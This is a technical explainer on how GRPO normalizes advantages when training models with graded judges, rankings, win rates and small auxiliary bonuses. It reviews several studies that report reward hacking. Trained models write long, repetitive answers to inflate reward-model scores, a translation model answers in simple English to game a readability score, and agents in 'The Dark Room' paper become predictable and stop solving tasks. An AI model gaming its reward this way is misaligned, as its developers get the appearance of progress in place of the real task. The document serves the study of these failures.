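| Generator and benchmark | Before training | DanceGRPO | Super-linear shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, GenEval | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, GenEval | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
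| FLUX.1 Dev, UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.08 | 60.64 | 62.60 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, UniGenBench++, long prompts | 69.22 | 65.72 | 68.32 |

On FLUX.1 Dev, the stronger generator, the new method mainly avoided damaging the model. It scored barely above the untrained model on GenEval and slightly below it on long prompts. The comparison changes both the power and the divisor, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

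The power also relies on large deviations being trustworthy. If a judge mistakenly gives one image a very high score, a positive γ increases that image's influence relative to the others. The power therefore suits a judge that makes many small errors better than one that policies can fool into giving very high scores.

### A floor under the divisor

An effective floor has to be far larger than the small constant already in GRPO's denominator, and comparable to the differences that matter:

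A = d / max(s, F).

This works like a fixed divisor below F, so near-ties stay small, and like group scaling above F, so prompts with very wide score ranges do not dominate.

DreamerV3 (2023), an earlier reinforcement learning method for games and control tasks, used a floor for this reason. It divides returns (the total rewards that follow an action) by max(1, range), where the range is a running average of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles. This shrinks large returns to a common scale but leaves small ones unchanged, so the method does not magnify noise when rewards are rare. DreamerV3 calculates the range from many situations together, whereas a floor in GRPO would apply to each prompt separately.

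F has to be well above the judge's noise level to shrink the advantages of equally good outputs. With noise of 0.2, the scores of equally good outputs in a large group have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a floor of 0.2 leaves their advantages almost unchanged. A floor of 1 cuts these advantages to a fifth and the sum of their squares to 4%. But it also nearly halves the advantages in a group where true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5, a difference the judge can detect fairly well. The floor also has to be chosen again for a judge that uses a different scale.

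### Weighting by reliability

A narrow spread does not always mean noise. A precise judge with errors of 0.01 could score outputs from 6.85 to 7.15 and be right about their order. Fixed divisors and floors would shrink those differences as well. A developer who has measured the noise can instead estimate how much of each group's variance reflects quality:

ρ = max(0, 1 − σ²(1 − 1/G) / s²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the judge's errors and G is the group's size. Multiplying the group-scaled advantages by ρ removes the near-tied group in the first table when σ is 0.2, but with the precise judge the same group keeps 99% of its advantages.

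Wang and colleagues, in their study of agents that act over several turns, give a mathematical reason to reduce the weight of such groups. They prove that, under group scaling, the average squared error in a group's contribution has a lower limit proportional to

σ² / (G × reward variance).

For a fixed amount of noise, halving a group's standard deviation quadruples this limit. Larger groups reduce it, but each extra output costs computation.

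Because s² comes from only a few outputs, ρ can be positive by chance. This happens in 39% of groups of four equally good outputs. Pooling the variance over many similar prompts gives a steadier estimate if the spread is about the same for each. The noise may change as the policy improves, so a developer would need to measure it again during training. Also, ρ doesn't measure consistent bias, so it can be close to 1 for a judge that reliably prefers the wrong thing.

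*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) estimates reliability without scoring any output twice. It calculates how far a reward model's weights can move before an output's advantage changes sign. If a tiny change would reverse the sign, a slightly different reward model might have produced the opposite sign, so the output deserves less trust. The calculation is simplest when advantages only subtract the group's mean, but the result also applies to group-scaled advantages because they have the same signs.

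### Dropping groups with too little spread

Filtering is already common for exact ties. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards questions whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples new questions until the batch is full. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) left these questions out of the loss without replacing them, which raised the performance that training eventually reached. The answers to these questions had zero advantage but had still counted toward the batch size. Permanently retiring any question that the model had answered correctly at least 90% of the time also raised eventual performance.

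With graded scores, exact ties are rare, so a filter needs a threshold above zero. Sun and colleagues recommend filtering out prompts with low reward variance, though their own method changes the advantages instead. Suppose the judge's noise is 0.2, groups have eight outputs, and the developer drops groups with a standard deviation below 0.28 (dividing by seven instead of eight). If both quality and errors follow bell curves, the effect depends on the true spread of quality:

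| Standard deviation of true quality | Groups dropped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 0.15 | 73% |
| 0.4 | 9% |

The threshold removes all but 6% of exact ties in quality, but it also removes most groups in the middle row, where 36% of the variance is real. Over many prompts, those groups could have helped train the policy. The exact ties that remain are the ones where noise happened to be largest, and group scaling gives them full-sized advantages.

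Filtering can also change the mix of prompts the policy trains on. If a judge scores poetry in a narrower range than code, a single threshold will remove more poetry. A developer can set separate thresholds for different kinds of prompts and check which prompts are removed. Replacing dropped prompts with new ones keeps the batch full, but generating and scoring the discarded groups still uses computation.

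### Large comparisons and current defaults

In the largest comparison, Khatri and colleagues found that group scaling, batch scaling and no division performed similarly. Their study of reinforcement learning on mathematics used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mainly with an 8-billion-parameter model. They chose batch scaling because it seemed theoretically sound and performed marginally better, and runs of 16,000 GPU-hours supported the choice. In general, they found that the method of normalizing advantages affected how efficiently a model learned more than how good it eventually became. The estimated final success rate varied by about 0.02 among three identical runs of the final recipe, so a small advantage for one divisor would be hard to detect.

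*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, describes the same three-way comparison, with the batch divisor calculated over minibatches. The choice had no significant effect on evaluation results or answer length, and Mistral used minibatch scaling.

Smaller studies disagree about which divisor is best. Ge and colleagues found group scaling better than batch scaling for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but Liu and colleagues found the reverse with 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The teams also used different data and training settings. Neither result contradicts the finding that the choice matters little in large runs.

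All these comparisons used mathematics problems with answers that a program could check. Khatri and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question, so group scaling could change the relative weight of two mixed groups by a factor of at most 2.1, far less than is possible with graded scores. A null result on mathematics is therefore weak evidence about training with a judge that gives one essay 7.00 and another 7.01. The DARLING experiment is more relevant to that case.

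By default, verl and Hugging Face's trainer still follow the original GRPO formula and divide by the group's standard deviation, though Hugging Face also offers batch scaling. DAPO kept group scaling too, while Magistral and the recipe from Khatri and colleagues divide by a standard deviation computed across more than one group. A developer who replaces a right-or-wrong checker with a graded judge and keeps the library's default settings will get the option that gives near-ties the most weight.

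## Replacing scores with ranks or win rates

The options in the previous section all start from numerical scores. Another proposal is to compare the outputs in a group with one another and reward each for its rank or the share of comparisons it wins, regardless of the size of the scores. One argument for this is that judges compare more reliably than they score, as the experts judging Chinese paintings did. But a rank doesn't show how close two outputs were, so it can fail on near-ties just as a forced label does.

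### Clustered scores and drifting pictures

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, studied image generators trained with reward models that score one picture at a time. Pictures made from the same prompt often get tightly clustered scores, which group scaling then spreads apart. Wang and colleagues call the result an "illusory advantage" and blame it for two failures they saw when training FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator. With the reward model HPSv2, scores kept rising while the pictures became oversaturated, and their quality began to collapse around step 160. With another, UnifiedReward, the pictures turned unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered, and the generator trained with it broke down sooner, as the explanation predicts, but this comparison covers only two reward models.

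Their method, Pref-GRPO, uses a judge that looks at two pictures and picks the better one. In a group of G pictures, the reward for picture i is its win rate:

w_i = (comparisons that picture i wins) / (G − 1).

The win rates then replace the scores in the usual GRPO formula, including the division by the group's standard deviation.

Training used 5,000 prompts with eight pictures each. The team's own benchmark, UniGenBench, has 600 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each picture for one to five requested features. Gemini agreed with the majority of five people on 83% of 400 such checks. The last three columns of the table are automated measures of picture quality that training did not use.

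| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

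Pref-GRPO did best on every measure. On UniGenBench, its largest gains over training on UnifiedReward scores were in writing text inside pictures (47.1 compared with 34.4) and in logical reasoning (44.1 compared with 32.1).

However, the quality measures reveal little about the drift. All three rate the HPSv2-trained model above the original, even though Wang and colleagues describe the trained model's pictures as oversaturated. Their evidence that Pref-GRPO avoids the drift is mainly sample pictures.

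### Every ranking has the same spread

Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they spread out between 0 and 1, so the divisor is no longer tiny. But a larger divisor does not shrink the update if the differences above it grow by the same factor. Group scaling fixes the total of a group's squared advantages, whether the rewards are scores or win rates. And if the verdicts put the outputs in a consistent order, the win rates are always evenly spaced:

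| Scores | Advantages from scores | Advantages from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 7.00, 7.01, 7.02, 7.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 2, 2.1, 2.2, 8 | −0.62, −0.58, −0.54, 1.73 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

Both columns use group scaling. For the near-tied group in the first row, switching to win rates changes nothing.

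Ranks do limit the influence of an extreme score, as the third row shows. In a group of eight, one output far above seven equal ones gets an advantage of 2.65 from its score, but the winner of a consistent ranking never gets more than 1.53. This helps if a few outputs exploit a weakness in the reward model. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues for ranks because a single extreme score shifts the group's mean, which can push the advantages of ordinary outputs toward zero or give them the wrong sign. But ranks also make small gaps count as much as large ones. In the third row, the step from 2.1 to 2.2 matters as much as the step from 2.2 to 8.

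When each group has two outputs, group scaling already keeps only which one scored higher. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the expected reward term then depends only on how often one output beats another.

Ranking removes the size of the differences between scores, so leaving out the division by the standard deviation doesn't bring it back. *GOPO* (2026) assigns evenly spaced advantages from +2 for the best output to −2 for the worst, whatever their scores. *ArenaFlow* (2026), a method for training agents, turns ranks into evenly spaced rewards from 0 to 1 and also divides by their standard deviation.

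### Four equally good pictures

A judge that compares pictures directly need not produce a consistent order, but forcing it to choose still creates differences between equals. Take four equally good pictures and one strict verdict for each of the six pairs. Each picture takes part in three comparisons. The six wins average 1.5 per picture, and no picture can win one and a half comparisons, so the win rates can't all be equal. If every verdict is a coin toss, these are the possible results:

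| Wins | Probability | Advantages with group scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 37.5% | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 37.5% | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 12.5% | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | 12.5% | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

Every row gives a full-sized update, with squared advantages that add up to 4. If the judge can call a tie and each tie counts as half a win, all four pictures have a win rate of 0.5 and there is no update.

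Even when the judge can declare ties, one stray verdict can bring back a full-sized update if advantages are still divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the judge compares four pictures and calls five of the six pairs ties but picks A over B. The win rates are 0.67 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.5 for the other two. With the division, the advantages are +1.41 for A, −1.41 for B and 0 for the others. Without it, A and B get +0.17 and −0.17, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 for the best and worst pictures in a clear ranking.

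Even without a tie option, the judge's contradictions contain useful information. When pictures are equal and the verdicts are independent coin tosses, some of them conflict, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Conflicts pull the win rates toward 0.5. Compared with a consistent ranking, the squared deviations of the win rates from their mean are on average smaller by a factor of

3 / (G + 1),

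which is 60% for four pictures and 33% for eight. A developer who only subtracts the mean would therefore automatically give weaker updates to groups that the judge cannot rank. Pref-GRPO collects all 28 verdicts for each group of eight, but its division by the standard deviation cancels this effect. Win rates calculated from a single set of scores never show it, because sorting numbers always gives a consistent order.

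When near-ties are decided at random, the errors largely cancel over many groups, but a consistent bias does not. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 to the score of the darker of two otherwise equal pictures. When a developer converts the scores into win rates, the darker picture wins every such comparison, just as it would if it were far better. Wang and colleagues describe win rates as robust to small biases, which is true when the real differences in quality are larger than the bias, but not when the pictures are equally good.

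They tested robustness by reversing each verdict with a probability of 10%. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the result of training on UnifiedReward scores. Random reversals average out, so this test does not cover a judge that is consistently biased in one direction.

### A better judge or a different reward

Pref-GRPO changes two things at once. It replaces scores with win rates, and it replaces UnifiedReward with UnifiedReward-Think, a different judge that reasons about the pictures it compares. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues also turned UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates. Niu and colleagues made a similar comparison for writing. They converted the scores of two existing reward models into ranks, then trained with their own Ranking Reward Model, which reads four responses together and outputs an order:

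| Benchmark and original judge | Scores | Ranks or win rates from the same scores | New comparative judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench, UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 64.32 | 69.46 |
| WritingBench, Skywork-8B | 72.88 | 73.64 | 81.33 |
| WritingBench, URM-8B | 73.12 | 74.71 | 81.33 |

In all three rows, changing only the form of the reward accounts for less than a fifth of the total gain, and most of the gain came with the new judge. The new judges also had different training, so this does not prove that comparing is better than scoring.

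Wang and colleagues conclude instead that the switch to relative preferences is the key stabilizing factor. They point out that converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates already greatly reduced the drift toward dark pictures. This is a fair point about stability, since the judge was the same. The limit on extreme scores could explain the reduced drift, but the size of the divisor could not, because group scaling makes the total size of the update equal in both cases.

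One useful test would be to train on UnifiedReward's scores without dividing by the standard deviation. If the illusory advantage causes the drift, this should largely stop it. Wang and colleagues expect that smaller advantages would only weaken the updates, because training would still reinforce errors in the score. If they are right, the division speeds up the drift but isn't its root cause. The GARDO experiments are consistent with this view, since removing the division recovered only part of the lost picture quality. A second test would keep the pairwise judge but change the reward. A developer could collect several verdicts per pair, fit Bradley-Terry scores to them, and train on those scores without the division. If the results matched Pref-GRPO's, the judge would explain Pref-GRPO's improvement.

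The evidence that the form of the reward matters is stronger for text. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) set each answer's reward to the fraction of answers in its group, including itself, whose scores are no higher than its own. They then subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning. REINFORCE++ normalizes rewards over the batch.

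| Task and policy | GRPO | REINFORCE++ | Group preference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama3-8B | 52.5% | 51.1% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 57.6% | 65.6% | 66.5% |
| Chat, Llama3-8B | 55.1% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Chat, Pythia-2.8B | 56.0% | 55.5% | 64.3% |

The group preference reward beat GRPO by 7 to 11 points. It beat REINFORCE++, which uses a single divisor for the whole batch, by less than a point in two of the four cases. Its results varied less when Zhu and colleagues changed the size of the reward model from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Models trained with GRPO and REINFORCE++ raised the reward model's score by writing very long, often repetitive answers, which did not happen with the group preference reward.

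Part of the difference may come from the KL penalty. Evenly spaced rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.29, while group-scaled advantages have a standard deviation of 1. With the same β, the penalty is about 3.5 times as strong relative to the evenly spaced rewards, and that alone would restrain a policy that exploits length. A GRPO run with a larger β would show how much of the gain comes from ranking.

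### Ranking answers that are all correct

Niu and colleagues also use ranks to create differences where a checker finds none, as in a group of mathematics answers that are all right. On a set of medium difficulty, the share of groups that gave GRPO an update fell from about 60% to 40% during training. Their method, RLRR, adds a small bonus for rank:

reward = correctness + τ × tanh(r_max / rank − 1),

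where r_max is the lowest rank in the group and τ is 0.1. Right answers always rank above wrong ones, shorter right answers above longer ones, and the Ranking Reward Model orders the rest. Every group then produces an update.

With groups of eight, RLRR averaged 55.3% across mathematics benchmarks, compared with 54.3% for GRPO. With groups of 16, where fewer groups are unanimous, both scored 55.4%.

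An experiment with random ranks raises doubts about why replacing scores with ranks works. Niu and colleagues kept right answers above wrong ones but shuffled the order within each kind. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 36.3% with GRPO, 37.5% with random ranks and 38.0% with the Ranking Reward Model. Random ranks therefore produced about 70% of the gain over GRPO without any information about which right answer was better.

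A likely reason is that RLRR also keeps a right answer's advantage from falling below −0.001 and a wrong answer's from rising above +0.001. If all eight answers are right, a random ranking makes some of them more likely and barely changes the rest, so training still reinforces correct answers. There is no such protection when a judge ranks essays, because no checker can verify that the last-place essay was also good.

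### When outputs compete for a fixed total

Win rates also change the objective a policy is trained to maximize. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward on the assumption that an output does not affect the rewards of the others. Win rates violate this assumption, which holds for ordinary scores, because every win for one output is a loss for another.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, published in November 2026, works out the consequences for advantages that subtract the mean and do not divide. In a group of K outputs, the expected update raises

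own reward − (effect on the rest of the group) / (K − 1),

where the effect is the change an output causes in the others' total reward. GRPO therefore credits an output for lowering the rewards of the rest. For a diversity bonus this is harmful, because an output that differs from the others raises their bonuses too, and GRPO counts that against it. In groups of two, the bonus cancels completely.

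For win rates, the effect on the others is exactly the opposite of the output's own gain, so in a group of K outputs the two terms add up to K/(K − 1) times the output's own reward. This factor is 1.14 in a group of eight. If win rates are the only reward, it just makes the training updates slightly larger. If a developer adds another reward that does not depend on the group, the factor gives win rates 14% more weight than intended in a group of eight.

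The average win rate in a group is always 0.5 when ties count as half a win, however good or bad the outputs are. A developer therefore can't follow progress by watching the training reward and needs a separate measure. Because no policy can raise the group's total reward, training can only improve an output's chance of beating the current policy's other outputs. Zhu and colleagues prove that under their reward, with unlimited samples and no penalty for leaving the reference model, the updated policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the previous one. The guarantee is modest because an unchanged policy would also win half, and the wins are judged by the reward model.

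The tournament analysis also shows that training on win rates generally doesn't follow the gradient of any fixed objective. This matters little when preferences have a consistent order, because training still moves toward the output that beats all the others. But preferences can form a cycle, for instance when judges prefer A to B for brevity, B to C for accuracy and C to A for style. Then no output beats all the others, and the policy may keep shifting among them.

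### Cost and generality

He et al. object in their GARDO paper that Pref-GRPO works only with preference-based reward models and that comparing every pair takes a lot of computation.

A group of G outputs has G(G − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Wang and colleagues measured the time their servers spent on rewards in each training step. With eight pictures per prompt, scoring took 3 seconds and comparing pairs took 7. With 16 pictures, the times were 5 and 22 seconds. They consider the increase moderate. These times correspond to one verdict per pair, so the order is not reversed to check whether the judge favors the picture it sees first. Checking both orders would double the number of verdicts.

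Comparing long outputs takes more compute. *ArenaRL* (2026), which trains agents to plan trips and write research reports, calls the compute needed for comparisons a central bottleneck and uses a knockout tournament instead of comparing every pair. After seeding, eight outputs need seven matches instead of 28. Fewer matches also provide less evidence, since a good output can lose early to the eventual winner. The Ranking Reward Model avoids separate matches by processing several answers at once. Niu and colleagues estimate that 100 training steps took 79 GPU-hours with it and 86 with a reward model that scores answers one by one.

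The objection about generality applies to the pairwise judge, not to win rates. A developer can calculate win rates from any numerical scores with very little computation, as Wang and colleagues did with UnifiedReward. GARDO (He and colleagues) does the same to compare reward models that use different scales. With right-or-wrong rewards, the conversion has no effect if ties count as half a win and the usual division by the standard deviation follows, because the win rates take only two values.

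How ties are counted matters more when the division is absent. Zhu and colleagues count a tie as a full win for both sides, which gives rare successes little credit. If only one of eight answers is right, that answer gets an advantage of 0.11, but it would get 0.44 if ties counted as half a win. On mathematics, their method averaged 47.4%, about the same as GRPO's 47.0%.

### When ranks are the better choice

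*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends ranks when a reward model's order is trustworthy but its scores are arbitrary, and ordinary GRPO when a program can check the answers exactly. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation already corrects for a scale that has been shifted or stretched evenly, but ranks also correct for one that has been stretched unevenly. For example, a judge might score all good essays between 8 and 9 but poor ones anywhere from 1 to 6, or a developer might retrain the reward model and change the shape of its scale. In both cases, the order can still be right even though the gaps between scores are no longer meaningful. Ranks also suit a judge that occasionally gives extreme scores.

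*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds that GOPO's advantage over GRPO grows as the reward model becomes noisier. That can hold when the noise distorts the gaps between scores but leaves most of the order intact. Noise changes the order of near-ties first, so a developer should check the order by repeating comparisons on outputs from the current policy.

Ranks are a poor choice when the size of a reward matters. Bereket and Leskovec trained models to state probabilities, and those models needed the heavy penalty for being confidently wrong. Ranking the answers would remove that penalty, much as group scaling did.

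A developer who wants the benefits of ranks without full-sized updates from near-ties can count small gaps as ties and skip the division. With the judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the scores of two equally good outputs differ by less than 0.55 about 95% of the time. If every smaller gap counts as half a win for each side, outputs scored 6.85, 6.95, 7.05 and 7.15 all get a win rate of 0.5 and produce no update, while outputs scored 2, 4, 6 and 8 keep their full ranking. The threshold discards real differences smaller than 0.55, and the developer has to measure it again whenever the judge's scale changes.

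## Adding small bonus rewards to a sparse main reward

A model that acts over many steps, such as one that looks for objects in a simulated house, often gets a reward only for finishing the task, which it may rarely do early in training. If it succeeds 10% of the time, 66% of its groups of four attempts contain only failures. All four attempts in such a group get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Designers therefore often add a bonus for something easier, such as following a format or predicting what will happen next, and keep it small so that it can't outweigh the reward for finishing.

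Keeping the bonus small may not limit its influence under group scaling. When every attempt in a group fails, the attempts tie on the main reward, so the bonus is the only difference between them, and scaling magnifies it.

### Why the coefficient cancels

Suppose each attempt's reward is

r_i = C + λ × b_i,

where C is the task reward, equal for all attempts in the group, b_i is the bonus score and λ is its coefficient. Subtracting the mean removes C. The standard deviation of the rewards is λ × std(b), so

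A_i = λ(b_i − mean(b)) / (λ × std(b) + ε) = (b_i − mean(b)) / (std(b) + ε/λ).

Apart from the tiny term ε/λ, the coefficient has disappeared. Four failed attempts with bonus scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give:

| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 | 0.002, 0.004, 0.006, 0.008 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0224 | 0.00224 |
| Advantages with group scaling | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
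| Advantages without the division | −0.03, −0.01, 0.01, 0.03 | −0.003, −0.001, 0.001, 0.003 |

Reducing λ has the same effect as raising ε. With ε at 0.000001, λ would have to fall to about 0.0000045 to halve the advantages.

If one attempt succeeds, the coefficient works as the designer intended. Suppose success is worth 10 points and the attempt with the lowest bonus succeeds. The standard deviation of the rewards rises to 4.3. The advantages of the attempts with bonus scores of 0.4 and 0.8 then differ by 0.009 with λ at 0.1 and by 0.0009 with λ at 0.01, compared with 1.79 when all four attempts failed.

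A smaller λ also reduces the bonus's share of the reward variance if something else varies among the failed attempts, such as a penalty for invalid actions. If the penalty has a standard deviation of 0.01 and is unrelated to the bonus, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the bonus's share from 83% to 5%. The group still gets a full-sized update, but most of it now comes from the penalty.

Dropping the division restores the effect of the coefficient λ on the advantages, but AdamW may cancel it again, because it largely cancels any factor common to all gradients. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves training unchanged if there is no KL penalty and the small constant in AdamW's denominator is negligible. If an agent fails every attempt for a long stretch, the bonus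 is the only signal, so changing λ just multiplies the whole signal by a constant. Once some groups contain successes, λ again controls how large the bonus is relative to the reward for success.

### Agents that learned to be predictable

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, July 2026) studied the problem in more than 70 training runs. The agents were Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Most runs used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. An agent received 10 points for success and none for failure, and lost 0.1 points for each invalid action.

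At each step, the agent also had to predict features of its next observation, including its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1, and the bonus was

λ × (this step's score − the previous step's score),

with λ usually at 0.1. This looks harmless, because the intermediate scores cancel over an episode and the total is never more than 0.1, or 1% of a success. However, the software calculated advantages for individual steps, pooling up to 200 steps from the four attempts in a group. Changes in the score from one step to the next therefore affected training even when they added up to almost nothing. In groups of failures, advantages reached sizes of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without the division.

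All eleven runs that kept this bonus throughout training, with ordinary group scaling and no other safeguard, collapsed. They covered all three model sizes, groups of 4, 8 and 16, and a second environment. These are the results for one run of each model size on ALFWorld:

| Model size | Success without the bonus | Success with the bonus | First check with no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 17.9% | 0.0% | Step 30 |
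| 4 billion | 42.9% | 0.7% | Step 85 |
| 8 billion | 45.0% | 0.0% | Step 65 |

By the end, the agents' predictions on ALFWorld were almost perfect and their episodes ran to the 50-step limit. Wang replayed 12 episodes from the collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent. It visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. It also made far fewer invalid actions, which made it look better behaved even though it solved no tasks. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

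The process reinforces itself. As the agent becomes more predictable, it succeeds less often, more groups contain only failures, and the bonus determines more of the updates. The share of groups with no successes eventually reached 100% in both runs where Wang tracked it.

Changing the coefficient made no consistent difference:

| λ | Largest advantages | Success near the end of training |
|---|---|---|
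| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0% |

The size of the advantages is weak evidence on its own, because group scaling would also produce full-sized advantages if the penalty for invalid actions caused most of the variation. Wang acknowledges this and did not record how much the bonus and the penalty each contributed. The case against the bonus rests on the runs with the same penalty but no bonus, which stayed healthy.

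Removing only the division by the group's standard deviation prevented the collapse. The 4-billion-parameter agent then succeeded 51.6% of the time near the end of training, compared with 49.5% for ordinary training without the bonus. Keeping the division but skipping groups with no successes also prevented the collapse, though the success rate reached only 39.6%. The agent also did not collapse with PPO, with RLOO, or with REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. It did collapse with GiGPO, which adds a second way of grouping steps but still divides by the group's standard deviation. These comparisons used one run each, but they all suggest that division within the group caused the collapse.

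The remedy has to be applied early. Wang removed the division from an agent that had already collapsed and trained it for 50 more steps, but every attempt failed, so the agent had no success to learn from. Gradually lowering λ to zero also failed when the schedule was slow, but a faster schedule that finished before the decline began left the agent at 40.1%.

Wang also replaced the prediction score with random numbers of the same variance. This roughly halved the success rate, to 23.4%, but it never got stuck at zero. The complete collapse happened only with a bonus that the agent could control. Random numbers enlarged by group scaling resemble a noisy judge's verdicts on near-ties.

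### A warning rule

Wang's early-warning rule raises an alarm once all three of these conditions have occurred:

- the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, has declined
- prediction accuracy has reached 95%
- average episode length has reached 95% of the limit

Entropy alone gave false alarms because it also fell in agents that were getting better at the task. Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs, then applied the rule to 14 others. It detected all three collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, and raised one alarm among the eleven runs that stayed healthy during training. The agent in that run later scored 38.6% in a larger test, below the 44.1% average for agents without a bonus, so the alarm may have been partly justified.

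Wang tested the rule on only three collapses and had already used two of the healthy runs to develop it. Wang never applied it to several runs that collapsed later. The rule also covers only agents that use up their steps. Two 8-billion-parameter agents collapsed without using up theirs after Wang trained them to imitate correct predictions instead of rewarding them for accurate ones.

### Other environments and the missing benefit

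The second environment, WebShop, simulates an online store and gives partial credit from 0 to 1, so groups seldom tie exactly. The bonus still ruined training. In a store with 1,000 products, the agent made little progress and ended at 1.0% success, compared with 60.4% without the bonus. With 1.18 million products, it performed about as well as the agent without the bonus for about 60 steps, then declined, and from about step 105 it never succeeded. Wang attributes the failures to task scores that differed too little within a group to outweigh the bonus, which makes this a case of near-ties instead of exact ones. Removing the division restored success in the smaller store to 59.4%.

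In HiddenRule-Gym, a puzzle environment that Wang built, the 1.7-billion-parameter agent had little skill for a bonus to damage. Without a bonus, it succeeded 10.7% of the time, compared with 7.7% for random actions.

Even when the bonus did no harm, it brought no measurable benefit on ALFWorld or WebShop. In the larger ALFWorld test, the agent trained without the division scored 52.9% with the bonus and 57.9% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. On HiddenRule-Gym, an agent trained with one version of the bonus scored 34.3%, compared with 10.7% without it, but that agent was also trained without the division, so the bonus may not account for the whole gain. Training the 4-billion-parameter agent to imitate correct predictions raised its success on ALFWorld, but imitating random words worked at least as well, so the improvement probably didn't come from learning about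 its surroundings.

Wang worked alone and tested one family of models with one kind of prediction bonus. Wang ran most settings only once, at a quarter of the usual training budget. Differences of five or ten points are therefore unreliable, but these limitations can't explain why success fell from over 40% to almost zero in run after run.

### When every attempt succeeds

The coefficient also cancels when all attempts get the full main reward. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 30 competition mathematics problems without an answer key. An answer earned +1 if it matched the group's most common answer and −1 otherwise. Matching answers also got an adjustment of at most 0.05 in either direction, based on patterns in the model's confidence. When all the answers agreed, this adjustment alone produced a full-sized update.

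Nothing collapsed during the two passes over the problems. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 25.5% with the majority reward alone, 26.0% with a random bonus and 27.6% with the better of two confidence bonuses. The confidence intervals for that bonus's lead over the other two methods include zero. Gwak and Ritter also note that some of the gain may come from any variation at all in unanimous groups.

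Group scaling sometimes removes the whole bonus. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a bonus that multiplies the reward of every correct answer in a group by the same factor. Wrong answers earn 0, so group scaling cancels the factor.

### Several qualities in one score

Developers often add up scores for several qualities, such as content, format and length. When two responses nearly tie on the main quality, a minor one can then determine the update. Suppose two essays score 7.01 and 7.00 for content, and the second gets 0.1 for its format. The totals are 7.01 and 7.10, so the advantages are −1 and +1. The format score has reversed the order, and the update is as large as if the second essay were far better.

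A quality can also dominate because its scores vary more. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when rewards are unrelated and groups are large, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 would have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models to translate English into Japanese, adding a score for accuracy to one for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned to answer in simple English, which the readability formula rated as very easy Japanese. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's output to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. Removing the division raised this to 42.6%, which was still worse than not training the model.

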